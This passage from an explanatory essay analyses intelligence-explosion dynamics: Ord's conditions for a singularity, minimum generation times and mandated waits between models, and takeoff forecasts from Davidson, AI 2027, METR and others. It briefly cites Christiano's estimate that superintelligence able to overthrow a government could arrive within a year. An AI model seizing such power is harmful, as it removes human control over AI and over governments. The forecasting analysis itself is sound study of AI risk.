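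In the example that passes, the steps are only slightly shorter. The nth step takes 1/n^1.01 years instead of 1/n, and adds 1/n to capability. Infinitely many of these steps fit into about 101 years, and the sum of their gains has no upper limit, so capability reaches infinity in that time. After the first fifty years, however, it has risen by only about 69.

The process without a singularity would seem far more explosive to anyone alive at the start. The theorem shows what is mathematically required, but it is a poor guide to how much people should worry about the next decade.

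### Faster than every exponential

Growth overtakes every exponential if its growth rate eventually passes every fixed level. A singularity also requires the growth rate to rise quickly enough. In the power-law equations that most models of automated research use, growth that overtakes every exponential always reaches a singularity, so the two are easy to confuse.

Ord separates them with the equation dA/dt = A × log(A). He suggests reading A as the number of AI researchers, each of whom becomes more productive as the group grows because they learn a little from one another. Going from a thousand researchers to a million doubles what each one contributes. The growth rate therefore rises forever, but so gradually that A never becomes infinite.

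This is a narrow exception in continuous models, but it becomes the normal case when improvement comes in steps that can't shrink toward zero. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure multiplies about 310-fold in the first year. The data would look like the approach to a singularity, even though this growth pattern never produces one.

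Shrinking doubling times can mislead in the same way. If a company releases a model every three months and each release brings more doublings than the last, the average doubling time falls toward zero while the generation time stays at three months. Ord therefore recommends measuring generation times separately and suggests governments could require leading labs to report them.

### Solomonoff's model

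Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model of faster chips meets both of Ord's conditions. As in Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation, each doubling of computing speed halves the wait for the next. The first wait is two years, so all the waits add up to four years.

Hans Moravec later found that a much slower speed-up could be enough. The steps still shrink fast enough to keep the total time finite if the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast, because the steps then have the same lengths as in Ord's failing example.

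Real chips don't behave this way, partly because AI researchers who think faster still have to wait for factories. If each generation of chips took at least three months, a very optimistic minimum, Solomonoff's process would follow its original schedule for four doublings, or 45 months. After that, speed would double every three months. This 16-fold annual growth would be extremely fast but still exponential.

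### A floor under the generation time

Ord expects every self-improvement loop to have a minimum generation time. Replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and improving the first stage of a model's training takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a finished model in seconds, but that software is only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so Ord expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements early.

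If each round of self-improvement brings the same percentage gain, a minimum time per round divides an explosion into stages. Suppose each round doubles efficiency, and automation shortens a round from a year to a month but no further. Progress speeds up from one doubling a year to 12, a gain of about 4,100-fold a year, and stays at that pace until the system nears some other limit, such as what the chips can do.

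A government could also require a minimum time between model generations. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry. In November 2026, he proposed a compulsory wait in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Under Ord's theorem, a fixed wait rules out a singularity however good the models become.

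Its effect on the next two years would be smaller. If r is 2 and discoveries make the AI workforce more productive only when a new model enters service, every three months, ten doublings take about 24 months instead of 19. With a new model every six months, they take about 28. By the time the continuous equation reaches infinity, the three-month version has made AI roughly 200 times as efficient.

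Requiring a wait also doesn't limit how much each model improves on the last. In the three-month version, the first new model is about one and a half times as efficient as the system it replaces, while the eighth is more than five times as efficient as the seventh. People would have the same time to examine each model, but the models would differ more and more from those they had examined before. Developers might also be able to avoid the wait by upgrading in small increments, depending on how the rule defined "much stronger".

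An intelligence explosion could be dangerous even without a singularity. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year.

### What the forecasts measure

Published forecasts of takeoff speed are hard to compare because they use different start and end points. In 2018, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year. Growth today is about 3%, so no such doubling is under way.

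Christiano's test is easy to apply, and it reflects how much time ordinary people and governments would have to notice the change. But it could miss a software intelligence explosion. If a laboratory went from human-level research to superintelligence in six months, economic output might still take years to rise while people built factories and reorganized their work, so the takeoff could count as slow.

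In a 2023 model for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Tom Davidson measured capability instead. He estimated the time between AI that could do 20% of the cognitive work in the economy and AI that could do all of it. His median was about three years, and he put the chance of it taking less than a year at roughly one in four.

In 2025, Davidson and Houlden estimated that once AI had taken over AI research, there was about a 60% chance that software improvements would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. In METR's forecasting pilot of the same year, AI experts gave a median chance of 20% that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, while forecasters with strong records gave 8%. METR's figures are lower largely because participants also had to judge whether AI would take over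 enough of the research by then.

### How AI 2027 has fared

In *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of this kind, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a month-by-month story of how an imaginary company might automate its coding, then its research, and reach superintelligence, all during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the scenario's measurable quantities were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Scores on a standard coding test and the estimated effect of AI on software research were behind. At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth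 in computing power and staff, the group moved that to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The dates then moved closer again. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Forecasts had moved only slightly earlier by August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed how they estimated the date (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They had relied on METR's time horizon, but nobody knew how long a horizon would correspond to full automation of coding.

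Ord raises a deeper problem with that measure. A model's time horizon grows as its errors become rarer, and it would be infinite if the model made no errors. Such a model would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still be bad at learning from experience or having original ideas.

METR's report on Anthropic led to a much larger revision in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the 1.7-fold speed-up implied by the report's figures put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. In August, they had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast.

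The 1.7 figure covers all progress, including the part that comes from larger training runs, which AI has not sped up. If half of progress normally comes from software, software research would have to be about 2.4 times as fast to produce that total. The comparable figure in the scenario is 1.9 times by the end of 2026.

All the forecasters now expect that in 2027 a company would prefer AI to the world's best human researchers. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. If both milestones came in 2027, less than a year would separate them.

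| Forecast | From | To | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI able to do 20% of cognitive work | AI able to do all of it | About 3 years |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 scenario | Fully automated coding | Superintelligence | Less than a year |
| Kokotajlo, February 2026 | Fully automated coding | Superintelligence | About 1 year |
| Eli Lifland, February 2026 | Fully automated coding | Superintelligence | About 2 years |

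### How much one report should change

The new dates depend heavily on which trend the forecasters extend. When Lifland and colleagues keep only the simulations that match METR's figure, their main model gives a median of February 2027 for superhuman AI researchers. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending what staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028.

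Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if AI progress has doubled in pace while training compute has grown no faster than before, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. If research depends equally on labor and experiments, researchers must be getting four to nine times as much done. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, the figure today may be nearer ten, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. If such gains keep compounding, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

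The same arithmetic is also a reason for caution, because if tenfold labor only doubles the pace of progress, progress rises much less than labor does. By the formula that Kwa borrowed from Greenblatt, 3.5 times the labor would have been enough to double the pace. The larger the true gain in labor, the more strongly experiments or diminishing returns must already be holding progress back.

METR's evidence bears more on when AI will take over research than on how fast progress will be afterward. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved his dates much earlier but became only moderately more confident in an explosion. He now thinks better models add much more research labor than he had assumed. The finding also counts against the most extreme view of the compute bottleneck, that extra labor barely helps unless computing power speeds up too. It does not test the milder view that a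 chip shortage would cap progress at several times today's pace. Davidson is still unsure whether an explosion will happen, which seems about right given how much of METR's evidence remains private.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data suggesting slower progress. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete inside the company with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario implied. Real work is messier than benchmark tasks, so the data are a good reason not to predict dates from a benchmark. They are weaker evidence against METR's finding, which concerns another company and does not rely on time horizons.

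In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 at a little under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. Lifland's median was about 2030 before the report. Since one report moved it by three years, the estimate was never precise to within a year, and it could move back.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gives a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil gives around 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Christiano is closer to Kokotajlo. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence able to overthrow a government could exist within a year. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says much faster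 gains are likely within a year or two.

The companies have been less specific about speed than about their goals. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In June, Anthropic's Favaro and Clark drew a timeline of AI development that ended with Claude building its own successors, a stage they dated "20XX?". They wrote that this stage had not arrived and was not inevitable.

### Comparing the four views

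The economic loop is slower at first than the software loop. If the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, as it has recently, it will take 70 months to grow a thousandfold, slightly longer than the software loop takes with an r of 0.8. Davidson and colleagues expect an explosion that includes chip production to begin more gradually than a software explosion, though it could later become very fast. Hanson's figures from economic history imply that the economy would eventually double every few weeks.

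Researchers have no agreed growth rate for content. At the rate that Patel and Han measured for better data, a thousandfold gain would take about 17 years. Growth may be faster than this, because their experiment left out training data written by AI. AI can build up useful content in days where a computer can check the answers, as in Go or mathematics.

The views also differ on who would benefit first, which depends partly on speed. Suppose a rival follows the leader four months behind and learns nothing from it. When the leader completes ten doublings, it is 2 times as efficient as the rival if r is 1, 3.5 times if r is 1.2, and 21 times if r is 2. A lead that hardly matters today could become very large in a fast software explosion, though leaks and copying would shrink it. Davidson and colleagues point out that an explosion requiring chip factories and power plants would spread the gains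 over more countries and industries.

| View | What compounds | Likely speed | Who gains first | What would slow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive architecture | Better general algorithms for learning and reasoning | Weeks to about two years after a threshold, if Yudkowsky is right | One AI or project | Few deep insights left to find, or long training runs to test them |
| Accumulated content | Knowledge, skills, data and tools | Years in most fields, but much faster where a computer can check the answers | Many developers and their customers | Secrecy, and skills that are hard to check or to learn from existing text |
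| Economic growth | Output that pays for more chips, power and data | Several years to build up, then possibly very fast | Owners of chips, factories and power plants in many countries | Construction times, nervous investors, and tasks that machines can't do |
| Automated AI research | Algorithmic efficiency, which supplies more AI researchers | About one to three years for a thousandfold gain if r is above 1, and longer if it is not | The company with the most chips and the best algorithms | Harder ideas, too few chips for experiments, and compulsory waits between models |
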